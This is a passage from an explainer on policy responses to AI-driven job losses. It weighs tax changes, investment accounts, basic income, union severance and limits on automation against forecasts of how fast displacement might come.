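Suppose a task costs $80 before tax if a clerk does it and $90 if software does. If taxes add 30 percent to the cost of labour and 5 percent to the cost of software, the employer pays $104 for the clerk or $94.50 for the software. The employer therefore automates the task, even though the software uses more resources. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that moving to an optimal tax system would raise employment by about 4 percent. The estimate comes from a model of the 2010s economy, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

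Taxing labor and capital at equal rates would discourage only automation that saves little. If software could do a clerk's task for $10, no reasonable change in the tax rate would save the clerk's job. Making training costs fully deductible would remove a related bias, since American firms can deduct the cost of equipment immediately but face more limits on deductions for training. The main objection to equal rates is that higher taxes on capital may reduce investment that raises productivity and wages. Cutting payroll taxes instead would avoid that problem but reduce government revenue.

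A tax on AI use, such as the token tax Amodei has suggested, would raise money as AI spread, but it would also make AI more expensive for a doctor who uses it to check a diagnosis. Companies could avoid it by running freely available models on their own computers. Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood think such a tax could make sense while people are the main consumers. They would consider taxing computing hardware instead if AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, although a hardware tax would discourage investment in computing.

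If income shifts from workers to owners, a government that relies on taxing wages collects a smaller share of the economy's income, though its total revenue could still rise. If it taxed labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 10 percent, its revenue in the Anthropic Institute's most extreme scenario would fall from 22 to 19 percent of GDP. Because the economy would be a third larger, it would still collect about 15 percent more money. It would need much of that to support the unemployed, so the case for new taxes depends on how much support people need as well as on how income shifts.

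The United States could also introduce a value-added tax, a tax on consumption that every other OECD country has. It would raise money whether people or machines did the work. But poor households spend most of what they earn, so the tax would take a larger share of their income unless the government compensated them.

### Shared ownership and basic income

One policy response is to help more people own investments, so that they share in any gains AI brings to owners. A 2025 federal law created investment accounts with $1,000 from the government for children born between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic wants to extend such accounts to adults, beginning with young people and workers in jobs exposed to AI, and to fund them partly with shares in AI companies.

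These accounts grow too slowly to help soon. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,400 after five years and $3,400 after 18. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts can't compensate people who lose their jobs in the near future. Larger payments would need a larger source of money, such as the national fund that OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed in 2021. It would collect 2.5 percent of large companies' market value each year, mostly in shares, and pay it out to all adults. The fund could pay people even if wages collapsed, but it would reduce the value of existing shareholders' stakes, and payments would fall whenever share prices did.

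A universal basic income pays everyone whether or not they work. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, around a tenth of GDP. Paying the same amount to 10 million displaced workers would cost $120 billion, but officials would have to decide who had lost work because of AI.

In the largest recent American trial, 1,000 low-income people received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The people who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. Altman helped fund the trial. The results suggest that most people keep working when they receive extra money, but they don't show how people would live if there were too few jobs.

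### Bargaining rights and slower deployment

Unions can negotiate over automation before it happens. In 2023, the union for Las Vegas hotel workers won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service for members who lose their jobs to new technology. Severance like this can deter automation that saves little while still allowing automation that saves a lot. Under the same terms, a claims clerk with 20 years' service would get $40,000. Her employer would need nearly 18 years to recover that if software saved $2,250 a year, but only one year if it saved $40,500.

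Severance protects only people who already have jobs. An employer can avoid it by not replacing clerks who leave, and may be more reluctant to hire permanent staff. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so wider protection would need new laws. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a union-backed bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. In May 2026, he signed an executive order on preparing workers and businesses for AI disruption.

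Governments could also slow displacement directly, for example by limiting how many jobs a firm may automate each year or by paying firms to keep staff. The argument for this is strongest when unemployment is high, because people who are laid off then lose much more in earnings. Anthropic says it would support such rules at the second level of disruption if they applied to every firm, since a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals.

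Slowing automation would also delay its benefits, such as faster decisions on disability claims. Firms in other countries might not have to follow the rules, and regulators would struggle to tell whether a firm cut a job because of automation or falling sales. Payments for keeping staff can support unproductive firms, and similar schemes during the pandemic attracted fraud. These drawbacks would be hard to justify if the slow forecast is right and people have decades to adjust.

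### What to do before the forecasts are settled

Better data, modern benefit systems and equal taxes on labour and machines are worth having under every forecast, because they address problems that already exist. Wage insurance and training linked to real vacancies are also fairly safe choices, because if AI displaces few people, few will use them and the cost will be small. Both would help even if AI creates more work than it destroys, since displaced clerks would still have to move into that work.

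A universal basic income, a large public fund or limits on automation would make sense mainly under the forecast of fast and large losses. Each would be expensive or disruptive whether or not the losses happened. Longer unemployment benefits are easier to prepare, because a law can extend them automatically when unemployment rises, and they cost almost nothing until then. A public fund that started after wages had collapsed would have to buy shares in AI companies when they might already be very expensive, so a government that takes the fast forecast seriously would have to start investing before it knew whether the forecast was right.
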